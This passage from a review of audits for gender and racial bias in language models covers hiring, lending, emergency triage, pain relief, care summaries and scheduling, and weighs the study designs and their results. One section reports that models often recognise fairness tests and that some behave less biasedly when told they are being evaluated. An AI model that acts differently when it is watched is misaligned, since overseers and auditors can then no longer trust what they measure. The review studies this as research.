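| 4 | Daniel, lost job | Laura, car accident |

Each name appears twice with each story and twice in each position, so sympathy for accident victims and a preference for the first appeal cancel out over the four prompts. No single prompt looks like a test of gender bias. The typical model split the money equally in only 28% of these pairs, and the average gap rose to $102.

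A gap of $102 is small when two people share $10,000, since one gets $5,051 and the other $4,949. The figure also averages the size of each model's gap and ignores its direction, so it does not show whether women or men got more. Chance can only increase such an average, and Lukk did not compare names within the same group, which would have shown by how much. The reason for the need had a larger effect, as people whose trouble had an outside cause got $469 more than people who had caused it themselves.

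### The same idea in hiring, lending and triage

In September, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The requests used material from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which includes 12 invented job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, all without names. They paired each of these with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two genders.

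The models answered in three formats. They rated one application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about one application, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed. The yes-or-no decision was whether to shortlist the applicant, approve the credit or send the patient to urgent care.

The disguised rankings extended Lukk's method to four candidates. Each set contained four applications of different quality, with one name from each racial group. Across all the sets, every group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position, so a consistent gap between groups would have to come from the names.

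Vohra and Ravikiran added two checks. For the placebo sets, they took all four names from one group, such as white women, and divided them into pretend groups. Any gap between pretend groups is a false alarm, so the placebo sets indicate how large a gap chance alone produces. For the second check, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with margins of error too wide to distinguish them from zero.

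### The result for race

Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test, which was whether Black job applicants did better relative to white applicants in ratings than in rankings. The difference between the formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. This interval includes a reversal of the size Lukk found, so little can be concluded from the main test alone.

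They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in three domains and three formats. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would look significant by chance. They therefore used a correction that sets a stricter threshold for the strongest result (0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014) and relaxes it step by step for the weaker ones. None of the 36 passed. Black applicants got slightly higher ratings than white ones in hiring and lending, and each of these results would have looked significant if tested alone.

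Failing to find a gap does not show that it is small. To test whether the gap in hiring was small, Vohra and Ravikiran collected more rankings and ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap of a size chosen beforehand. They chose 0.067 positions, the penalty Lukk had found for Asian claimants. The data ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions for Black job applicants. In lending and triage, there were only enough rankings to reliably detect gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 positions could have gone unnoticed.

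The study also differs from Lukk's, whose ranking task did not allow ties. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's appeals to their five models, both racial effects had the same direction as before, but neither was clearly different from zero. The reversal might depend on something in the charity appeals, or on forcing the models to rank people.

### The result for women

Nine of the 36 comparisons were between women and men, and none of those passed the correction either. The appendix also gives the difference between formats. A positive number means that women did better in ratings than in rankings, in standard deviations:

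| Domain | Difference for women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.03 | −0.14 to +0.20 |
| Lending | +0.01 | −0.16 to +0.18 |
| Triage | −0.01 | −0.18 to +0.16 |

These numbers do not by themselves show that the models treated women and men equally, because a model that favoured women by the same amount in both formats would also score zero. The equivalence tests covered only Black and white applicants, so their limits do not apply to women.

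The rankings may not compare women with men. Vohra and Ravikiran do not state how they distributed the genders across the sets. In Lukk's racial comparisons, everyone in a set had the same gender. If Vohra and Ravikiran kept that arrangement, women were never ranked against men, and both would have about the same average rank however strongly a model favored women.

The ratings are better evidence, because each application appeared under 20 women's names and 20 men's. In hiring, the ratings had an 80% chance of detecting a racial gap of 0.05 standard deviations. The gender comparison used twice as many names as the one between Black and white applicants, so it was probably at least as sensitive and should have detected a gap of 0.09, the average advantage for women in Rozado's one-at-a-time ratings. The result fits the small gaps that Gao, Jiang and Yan found in the newest models' callbacks.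 It does not contradict the preference for women in Rozado's paired CVs, because the two studies required different kinds of answer.

### Why a forced choice may mean little

Vohra and Ravikiran also had the models rank four copies of the same application that differed either in names suggesting different races or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied them every time. The researchers left out a version that forbids ties, because a model with no preference would have to answer arbitrarily.

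*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), a study of ethnic background, had nine open models compare CVs that differed in a short section on interests and community work. When the models could call a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs. When they had to choose, the models mostly picked whichever CV came first. The forced choices also gave a selection ratio of 0.39 relative to the Anglo applicants, far below the 0.8 threshold that American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination, but this disparity disappeared when the models could call a tie.

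The invented company that chose Daniel Harris over Laura 64 times in 100 has the same problem. The number of times it chose Daniel is:

times Daniel is preferred + (ties × share of ties that go to Daniel)

At least three quite different models fit the result:

| Prefers Daniel | Prefers Laura | No preference | Ties that go to Daniel | Daniel chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36 | 0 | None to break | 64 |
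| 28 | 0 | 72 | 50% | 64 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 64% | 64 |

*BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forced choices alone cannot distinguish cases like these. In the last row, the names still matter, because the company listed each Harris first equally often. But they matter only when the model has no other basis for choosing, so a single extra qualification might remove the effect.

Forced choices can still reveal real preferences that tied scores hide, which supports Bai and colleagues' use of relative decisions. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of answers that a model had scored equally, although one answer in each pair was better by the study's reference standard. When the model had to compare the two directly, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time. The most revealing format may vary, however. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study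 of ethnicity and gender in hiring, found its clearest gender gap when models scored and shortlisted candidates, and a less consistent gap in direct comparisons.

Even allowing a model to declare a tie can affect its other answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had models compare two summaries with or without an "Equal" option. Offering the option raised the share of DeepSeek's choices that went to the first summary from 75.6% to 84.5%. The option can shift a model's choices even if the model never selects it.

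### The advantage of coming first

In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first moved up an average of 0.11 positions, or about one place in every nine rankings. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap in the rankings. The difference is within the margin of error, so the effect of position may not be larger than the demographic one.

A position effect can look like gender bias. If software sorts applicants by first name, Daniel always appears above Laura, so a model that favours the top of the list will favour Daniel. Labels can have a similar effect. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), one model was good at finding the right person among 15 candidates when that person came first, largely because the first candidate was labelled "A".

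Rozado swapped the names within each pair, so a preference for the first CV cannot explain why the models chose women more often. That preference would make the women's advantage look smaller, because a model that always chose the first CV would choose women half the time.

### Gaps that the design creates

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a large racial gap that did not exist. They had reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test, and under one new wording Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall 0.32 points behind white applicants'. But the schedule that matched names to applications had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with white names averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to −0.01.

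Morla and colleagues found a different error in an early draft of their own work. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest average scores of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same request. The gap between groups was about 2.4 times the gap between runs, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers. For numbers that follow a bell curve, the expected gaps are about 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations, a ratio of 2.25. Nearly all the apparent disparity came from comparing six groups with two runs.

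### When a model recognises a test

A model might also behave better because it recognises a test of fairness. Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran both cite Needham and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models often detect when someone is evaluating them. To measure this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked about the purpose. In one version, the model chose from a list of purposes that included a fairness test. In the other, it answered in its own words:

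| Request | Tied rankings | "Fairness test", from the list | "Fairness test", in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, placebo names | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The list of options evidently suggested the answer, since the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the placebo sets, which compared no real groups. Their unprompted answers are more credible, though these were scored with a keyword rule that nobody had validated separately. By that measure, the disguise almost always kept the models from recognizing the fairness test.

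These results do not show that recognition caused the ties. The models recognised a test whenever the applications were identical, and identical applications are a good reason for a tie. Lukk's equal splits have the same problem. A model may have recognised an audit, repeated what it learned from similar examples in training, or treated equal cases equally. The principle of equal treatment, though, should also apply when the comparison is less obvious.

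*Value Leakage* (2026) provides more direct evidence, though it measured bias from models' own values rather than gender bias. In one experiment, telling the model at the start of the prompt that it was being evaluated greatly reduced this bias, so at least some models answer differently when told they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use.

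Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open models would use for a person with some physical feature, such as long hair or a moustache. Some prompts read like ordinary text and others like test questions, and some mentioned gendered pronouns. They measured the change between two versions of a prompt as half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". For example, if the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20% in one version and 30%, 25% and 45% in the other, the changes are 30, 5 and 25 points, and the score is 0.30.

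Most models averaged about 0.5, a large change. Prompts that looked more like bias tests generally made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published tests, the bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

They do not conclude that the models knew about the test. Models learn that different kinds of text contain different words, and discussions of gender bias probably contain more neutral pronouns than ordinary stories. Some of the prompts also changed the question. Even a model that had never seen a bias test should respond differently to a request for "the word" that comes to mind than to a request for "the gendered pronoun".

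### Artificial tests and realistic tasks

If small changes in a prompt matter this much, a model's score on an artificial test may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared standard tests of gender and occupation with three longer writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English. They found no significant correlation between the two sets of results.

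One standard test uses pairs of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". It measures whether a model is better at working out who the pronoun refers to when the sentence fits the stereotype. In the corresponding story task, the model writes about a child who grows up to be a physician, and the researchers count how often the child is a boy.

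In the 2024 version of the study, Lum and colleagues tested seven models. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one had the least bias on all three standard measures. When they applied the same measures to the three writing tasks, that model had the least bias in only two of the nine results. Picking one of the three sizes at random would be right in about three. Results also differed among the writing tasks, so replacing an artificial test with one realistic task would not be enough.

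The study gives researchers a reason to check whether hiring tests predict hiring decisions, especially before they use a word association test to approve a hiring tool. It doesn't show that the tests fail to do so, because it covers only seven models, all of them old, and none of its tasks involves choosing between applicants.

### How much the null result rules out

Researchers who think that models are biased have several replies to Vohra and Ravikiran. The first is that a racial gap too small for the original hiring rankings to detect could still matter to people near a cut-off. Those rankings could reliably detect only racial gaps of about 0.25 positions or more, although the hiring ratings could detect small gaps.

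Names are also a weak cue, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not check how well each model connected them with a gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names with dialect, earlier conversations and direct statements, and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions. The instructions can matter too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised pay estimates in three of four models when the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it told the model to act as a senior expert. Still, names alone produced a preference for women in Rozado's study, so a weak cue cannot be the whole explanation.

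The prompts were also very simple, with an application and a few lines of instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple prompts can hide bias. Their models treated applicants almost equally until the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every gap favoured women over men or Black applicants over white ones. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test was much less selective, with models shortlisting 56% of applicants.

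Reasoning was off in four of the five models and set to the minimum its maker allowed in the fifth, but employers may well leave it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009, so reasoning might strengthen the null result for race. They don't report an equivalent figure for women. Apsel and Jones warn that reasoning models may score lower for bias on a particular test while remaining biased in other ways.

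The small number of applications is probably the most serious limitation for gender. A test with 12 job applications can't show much about how bias varies between occupations, and opposite gaps like those in the PNAS study could cancel out. Vohra and Ravikiran found that removing any one application changed none of their main results by more than 0.02. But a single application's gap could differ from the average by 0.22 and still pass this check, because removing one of 12 applications changes the average by only an eleventh of that difference.

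Morla and colleagues got a different result from the same 12 job applications. They ran four models under several sets of instructions and found small but consistent differences between groups in four of the hiring tests, with white men's names scoring lowest in all four. The differences were only 0.16 to 0.31 times the usual variation between repeated answers to the same request, so they would rarely change a decision. Still, they are more consistent with models favouring women than with no bias at all.

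### A test that both sides could accept

A fair test would start with the format the employer uses, which may be the only one an auditor of a commercial tool can test. Researchers with more control should compare ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of the same applicants. They should allow ties and report how many occur, then run a separate test that forces the model to choose, showing every pair in both orders. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) goes further and recommends not giving the model a list of answers, because any way of presenting one is arbitrary.

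The applications should differ in quality, as real ones do, and each should appear equally often under women's and men's names. Women and men must compete in the same sets. The audit should include many applications from occupations with low, medium and high shares of women, so that gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out in the average. Some versions should state the applicant's gender or use wording found in real CVs, and the prompts should include the company details and selection limits that an employer would use. The model's reasoning mode should be on if the employer leaves it on.

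Placebo names would show how large a gap can arise by chance. Planted gaps, which should include the sizes in dispute, would show the smallest real gap the test can find. Smaller preferences take much more data to detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% threshold, a forced-choice test needs about 400 independent pairs if the model chooses women 57% of the time, 2,200 at 53%, and nearly 20,000 at 51%. Showing the same 12 applications thousands of times doesn't meet these requirements, because the repeated pairs aren't independent.

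Before collecting the data, both sides would also have to agree on the smallest gender gap that matters. Vohra and Ravikiran took their limits from racial gaps in charity appeals. An employer could set a more relevant limit by using its own records to calculate how large a gap in scores would change who gets an interview.

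## Whether the findings hold in medicine, care and lending

Most of the evidence so far comes from hiring, but the four views also lead to predictions about hospitals and banks. If safety training only hides stereotypes, a model should deny any preference between patients but still choose between them along stereotyped lines. If a model repeats the patterns in its training data, it should reproduce existing gaps in medical care, such as weaker pain relief for women. If it generally favors women, it should give them more urgent treatment and more loans. If audit results depend largely on the design of the test, they should change with the names, wording and software settings.

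### When a difference between women and men is correct

A doctor sometimes has a good reason to score Laura Harris differently from Daniel, though an employer rarely does. If both arrive at an emergency department with sudden pain in the lower abdomen, a nurse would be right to see Laura first. She might have an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding.

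*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) described the same patient to four models as a man and as a woman, and asked for possible diagnoses. It counted a mismatch if, for example, the man's list included pulmonary embolism (a dangerous blood clot in the lung) and the woman's list had a panic attack in its place. That difference is hard to defend, because a clot that fits the symptoms belongs on both lists.

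Many cases fall between these two, because some diseases are more common in one sex. Suppose a disease explains a set of symptoms in 15% of men and 5% of women. A test result 50 times more likely in people with the disease than in people without it raises those probabilities to about 90% and 72%. A result 500 times more likely raises them to 99% and 96%. A model may therefore reasonably start from different probabilities for men and women, but the gap should shrink as the evidence about the individual patient gets stronger.

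The probability of a condition also doesn't determine how urgently a patient needs care. Heart attacks are less common in young women than in young men, but a study of patients under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack found that women died at more than twice the rate of men of the same age. Young and Matthews (2026) cite this finding in *EQUITRIAGE* as one reason for testing how models rank emergency patients.

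Researchers usually leave out cases where a difference between the sexes would be justified. Young and Matthews removed 4,577 obstetric visits from their hospital data and did not swap the sex in another 22 cases, such as prostate complaints. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* dropped 44 of 330 cases because the diseases were much more common in one sex. In the remaining 286, GPT-5 made the right diagnosis from text in 80.5% to 82.3% of attempts for every patient sex and race and with all three prompts. Dropping cases makes any remaining gap easier to interpret, but it also narrows the test, so that a model that never considered pregnancy would pass.

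Another method is to compare a model's answers with the real difference between the sexes. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) did this for GPT-4o and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, using estimates of how the disorder's three subtypes are distributed among women and men. The size and direction of the model's gender associations depended on whether the prompt used gendered words or only names. The estimates may be a flawed standard, because if doctors have overlooked the disorder in girls, a model that matches the recorded figures will also underestimate how common it is among them.

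### Stereotypes about surgeons and nurses

In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the tests devised by Bai and colleagues to medicine. They tested ten models between May and July 2025: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two versions of DeepSeek and six sizes of Qwen3. Five of their 24 sets of words concerned gender, mostly the roles of doctors and nurses. On the word association test, the gender sets averaged 0.40, close to the 0.38 for all sets and well below the 0.61 for race.

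One prompt in the decision test asked which of two surgeons, Jeffery and Anna, should take the "confident" role in an operation and which should take the "submissive" role. Across all categories in the test, 66.4% of decisions followed the stereotype. Hospitals do not assign surgeons submissive roles, and the model invented the people it was judging, as it did with Julia and Ben in the workshop example.

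The study's claim that associations predict decisions is hard to accept for gender. Jia and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.055 for DeepSeek-Chat, which means the odds of a stereotyped decision fall by a factor of about 18 when the association score rises by 1. Bai and colleagues had found that the odds rose with the score. Jia and colleagues suggest that strong stereotypes trigger a model's safety filters and weaker ones do not. That is possible, but mistakenly reversing one of the two scales would produce the same number.

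The gender results also provide little evidence about patients. A model that associates surgeons with men might affect a hospital's staffing without affecting how the hospital treats patients. Teaching cases written by models involve patients more directly. Sorich (2026) examined 36,000 case descriptions from the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and found that the descriptions frequently repeated gender stereotypes about common conditions.

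### Pain relief

Pain is a good test of bias because no instrument measures it, and clinicians have to judge it from the patient's words and behaviour. In one emergency department study, women and men reported similar pain, but 60% of the women and 67% of the men received pain relief, and 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. Young and Matthews (2026) cite this study in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* but describe the human evidence as less uniform for sex than for race.

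In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Some ran with reasoning both on and off, which made 24 configurations. The models assessed six pain cases written for the study, and most also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a woman and as a man from each of four racial groups, with gender and race either stated or signalled by a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews then compared the responses for each other group with those for white men with the same case.

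None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in the pain ratings were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. Neither women's nor men's ratings were consistently higher. Under one of the two cues, the largest difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B was a rating about a tenth of a point lower for white women, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance.

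The findings on opioid decisions are less certain. For nine of the 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases, the data could not rule out a gap of ten percentage points in who was offered the drug, and the gap in the human study was eleven points. The correct answer in all 50 cases was to offer an opioid, and in nine of the 17 configurations that assessed them, the white man was offered one at least 95% of the time. A small bias rarely changes an answer that clear. Young and Matthews also did not start with a hypothesis about sex, and they call the comparisons by sex exploratory.

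They found two ways a test like this can mislead. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit built on such cases would find no bias because the models had made no judgement. Later, Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker. When the other groups were compared only with the second name, Todd Walsh, the difference shrank from 0.13 points to 0.01.

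Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white man, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B differed by about 25 percentage points, though one was compressed to run on a local computer and the two ran on different software. A hospital's choice of model and settings could therefore affect Laura Harris's treatment more than her sex does.

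*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication, but Young and Matthews found no such pattern in a test that included several later versions of Qwen. The difference may come from the model or the task, since the first study asked about patients' needs more broadly.

### Urgency in the emergency department

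Most emergency departments in the United States rank patients on a five-level scale, from 1 for someone who needs resuscitation to 5 for someone who can wait. For their triage study, Young and Matthews built cases from real records at a Boston hospital, including each patient's complaint, vital signs and medication. The records had no names, so they added invented ones. Five models assigned a level to each of 9,346 patients twice, once as a woman and once as a man.

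The level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, but these figures combine the effect of gender with ordinary instability. In another part of the study, the researchers removed the name, age and sex, which should have made the two versions of each case identical. The last column below gives the results of this test, which works as a placebo. The two middle columns are calculated from the study's ratios, assuming that every changed pair counted towards those ratios.

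| Model | Pairs that changed | Woman ranked less urgent | Man ranked less urgent | Pairs that changed without name, age or sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Nemotron changed its answer more often when it was given no gender, so its 43.8% is mostly not evidence of bias. The same is true of Mistral's 12.7%. Removing the patient's age may have made these models less certain, so the last column is only a rough guide to the noise. Gemini, by contrast, gave almost the same answers every time until the name and sex changed.

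Noise should affect women and men equally, so the direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number. DeepSeek ranked the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, with a 95% interval from 1.90 to 2.44. Gemini's ratio was 1.34. The differences for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could be due to chance, and Nemotron ranked the man as less urgent slightly more often. Out of 1,000 women, DeepSeek would rank about 44 more below identical men than above them, and Gemini about 17 more. For comparison, Young and Matthews cite a study of over 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which the same case received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman.

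When the researchers changed only the stated sex and kept the name, Gemini's bias disappeared, but DeepSeek still disadvantaged women by a ratio of 1.57. An ordinary audit that changed only the stated sex would therefore have missed Gemini's bias.

A hospital that checked DeepSeek against its patients' later outcomes might also have approved it, because admission rates for women and men at the same level differed by only 1.3 percentage points. If the model ranked women too low, women at a given level should be admitted more often than men. However, the real women and men in the data had different illnesses, and such differences can hide unequal treatment of identical cases.

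These results don't measure how the models would perform at a real front desk, where a nurse can see whether a patient is pale or struggling to breathe. With the standard prompt, the models matched the level that hospital staff assigned in only 35% to 44% of cases.

### Summaries of care records

A model can also influence care without making a decision. Social workers in Britain have begun to use models to summarise long case notes, and a manager may read only the summary before deciding how much help a person gets. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries for gender bias using records of 617 older people from a London local authority. He removed records that mentioned domestic violence or would not make sense for the other sex, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He then produced a female and a male version of each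 record and had four models summarise both at six lengths.

Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma described the same needs more plainly when they belonged to a man:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma often wrote that a woman managed well "despite" her limitations. It also often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes..."), while a man's began with his condition. In one pair of summaries, the man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma was omitting details from the women's summaries rather than inventing illnesses for the men. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms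 and found only 18 cases in which a summary included a diagnosis that was not in the original.

Software that rates the tone of a text, a common way to measure bias, would have been misleading here. It scored Gemma's summaries of men as more negative, which would suggest bias against men in a job reference. But care services go to people with the greatest needs, so a negative summary can help the person it describes.

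The differences are also smaller than the examples suggest. Across 3,702 summaries for each sex, Gemma used "unable" about 10 times per hundred summaries for men and 7.5 times for women. Words about physical health were only about 5% more common for men. Rickman did not test whether managers allocate less care after reading the women's versions. Both models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence that bias varies between models than that current models have the same bias as Gemma.

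### Appointments for transgender patients

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) compared how models treat transgender patients and cisgender ones, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. The researchers gave seven models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta the role of a scheduler with one free appointment and two patients. The models received each patient's name, age, gender identity and sex at birth. The researchers used 100 pairs, listed each pair in both orders, and ran the test for eight kinds of appointment in English and Spanish. When asked directly, every model answered that both patients should be treated equally.

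The models' choices followed stereotypes. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health. Most models preferred cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care, and most also preferred them for prostate examinations.

A transgender man who still has a womb and ovaries needs the same screening as a cisgender woman, and the rarity of patients like him is no reason to make him wait. Most people who need a gynaecologist are cisgender women, but this does not justify the second pattern, because how common a need is does not determine how strong it is. Llama 3 70B refused one transgender patient an ultrasound of the womb on the mistaken basis that gender-affirming care had made it unnecessary.

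When the models had to explain their choice, the bias often shrank in gynaecology and prostate care. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite moved noticeably closer to an even split, while Grok 3 kept a strong preference for cisgender patients. Requiring an explanation made little difference to appointments for sexually transmitted infections, and it increased the preference for transgender patients in mental health. One plausible reason is that the mental health choice is easy to justify in respectable terms, such as that transgender people are vulnerable, while denying someone a gynaecologist is hard to justify.

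The patients' profiles contained no medical information, so Hirsch and colleagues repeated the test with symptoms added. A doctor had sorted the symptoms into high and low urgency, and the researchers gave both patients symptoms of the same urgency. The bias shrank but did not disappear. The smaller bias is probably the better estimate for a real clinic, where a scheduler would normally know why the patient had called.

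### Loan applications

Few studies of AI lending vary the applicant's gender, and many vary only race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared mortgage applications with typically Black and typically white names and found no difference in Gemma 3 12B's approvals. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) used a prompt in which a "Black" or "white" man walks into a bank, so all the applicants were men.

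The largest test of gender is by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, who were looking for influences that models do not mention. Their software works in four steps:

1. A model reads some applications and guesses which details might affect a decision.
2. For each guess, it writes two versions of an application that differ in that detail.
3. The tested model approves or rejects both versions and gives its reasoning.
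4. The software reports a hidden bias if the detail clearly changed the decisions but the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Researchers tested seven models for hidden gender bias using 2,500 artificial loan applications. Five models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, without giving gender as a reason: Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and QwQ-32B. In a similar test of university admissions, three models favoured women by up to 6 points. The researchers found no hidden bias towards men in either task.

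Arcuschin and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds because strict statistical tests miss small biases. However, the estimates may overstate the size of the biases that were detected. The software stopped testing early when the evidence was strong, as it did for three of the five models, and stopping at a striking result tends to inflate the measured effect. The direction of the bias is more certain, because the researchers found a gender bias in all five repeats of the loan test with Gemma 3 12B and never found a contradictory one.

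*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants, while human participants showed weaker and less consistent preferences. The research covered about 43,000 simulated decisions and 1,000 people, according to *AI systems show systematic biases in decision-making, study finds* (Çelebi, 2026). Its scenarios measured trust, for example in a small business owner seeking a loan, and judging trust may draw on different associations than assessing financial data does.

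*MASCA* (2025) tested a credit system in which several models work together. Switching 115 applicants from male to female changed 14 outcomes and lowered the system's accuracy from 65% to 58%. If each outcome was a simple approval or rejection, 11 of the changes made a correct decision wrong and three did the reverse. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Removing gender lowered accuracy further, to 51%, which suggests that the system was sensitive to any change in its input. The lower accuracy doesn't show whether women got fewer loans, because approving a bad loan and refusing a good one both count as errors.

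### Egyptian loan officers

To judge whether a model would make lending fairer, we need to know how people make lending decisions without it. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) ran an experiment with 720 loan officers at 29 microfinance institutions in Egypt. The officers read real past applications under randomly assigned names and earned bonuses for approving loans that had been repaid and rejecting those that had not. They approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name. For instance, if they approved 65 of 100 applications under women's names, they would approve about 69 of the same applications under men's names.

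Because Jung knew what had happened to each loan, she could find out where the gap came from:

| Type of loan | How much more often officers approved it under a man's name |
|---|---|
| Later repaid | 1.2% |
| Later defaulted | 14.7% |
| High credit score | 0.8% |
| Low credit score | 16.8% |

The officers treated good applications almost equally but were more lenient towards men on bad ones. Jung calls this generosity to men rather than harshness towards women. A bank could therefore close the gap by rejecting more weak applications from men, without approving any more from women. None of the studies of AI lending separates generosity from harshness. The models that favoured women may have been approving good applications that would otherwise have been rejected, or loans that would fail. The applications were artificial, so there are no repayment records to show which.

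The officers also took the Implicit Association Test on gender and careers. Their average score showed a moderate association between men and careers, but officers with high scores were no more biased in their loan decisions than officers with low ones. This is another case in which a measure of association failed to identify who discriminates, here among professional decision-makers. Telling officers their scores did not appear to reduce the gap, but higher bonuses for accurate decisions closed it.

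In a second round, some officers received advice from a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Their decisions improved, but those who could question the chatbot were more likely to follow a mistaken recommendation to approve when the applicant was a man. They asked more questions about women's applications and disagreed with such recommendations more often. Officers who could only read the advice showed no such pattern. Jung kept the advice the same whatever the name on the application, so the gap came from the officers.

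The 6.2% found in Egypt is not an estimate of bias among bankers in general. In a 2017 survey, 37% of Egyptians strongly agreed that men make better business executives than women, compared with 2% of Americans. Jung also chose loans with middling credit scores, where officers have the most discretion. Earlier experiments in Turkey and Ethiopia found no bias in approvals or evaluations.

### Which view fits each domain

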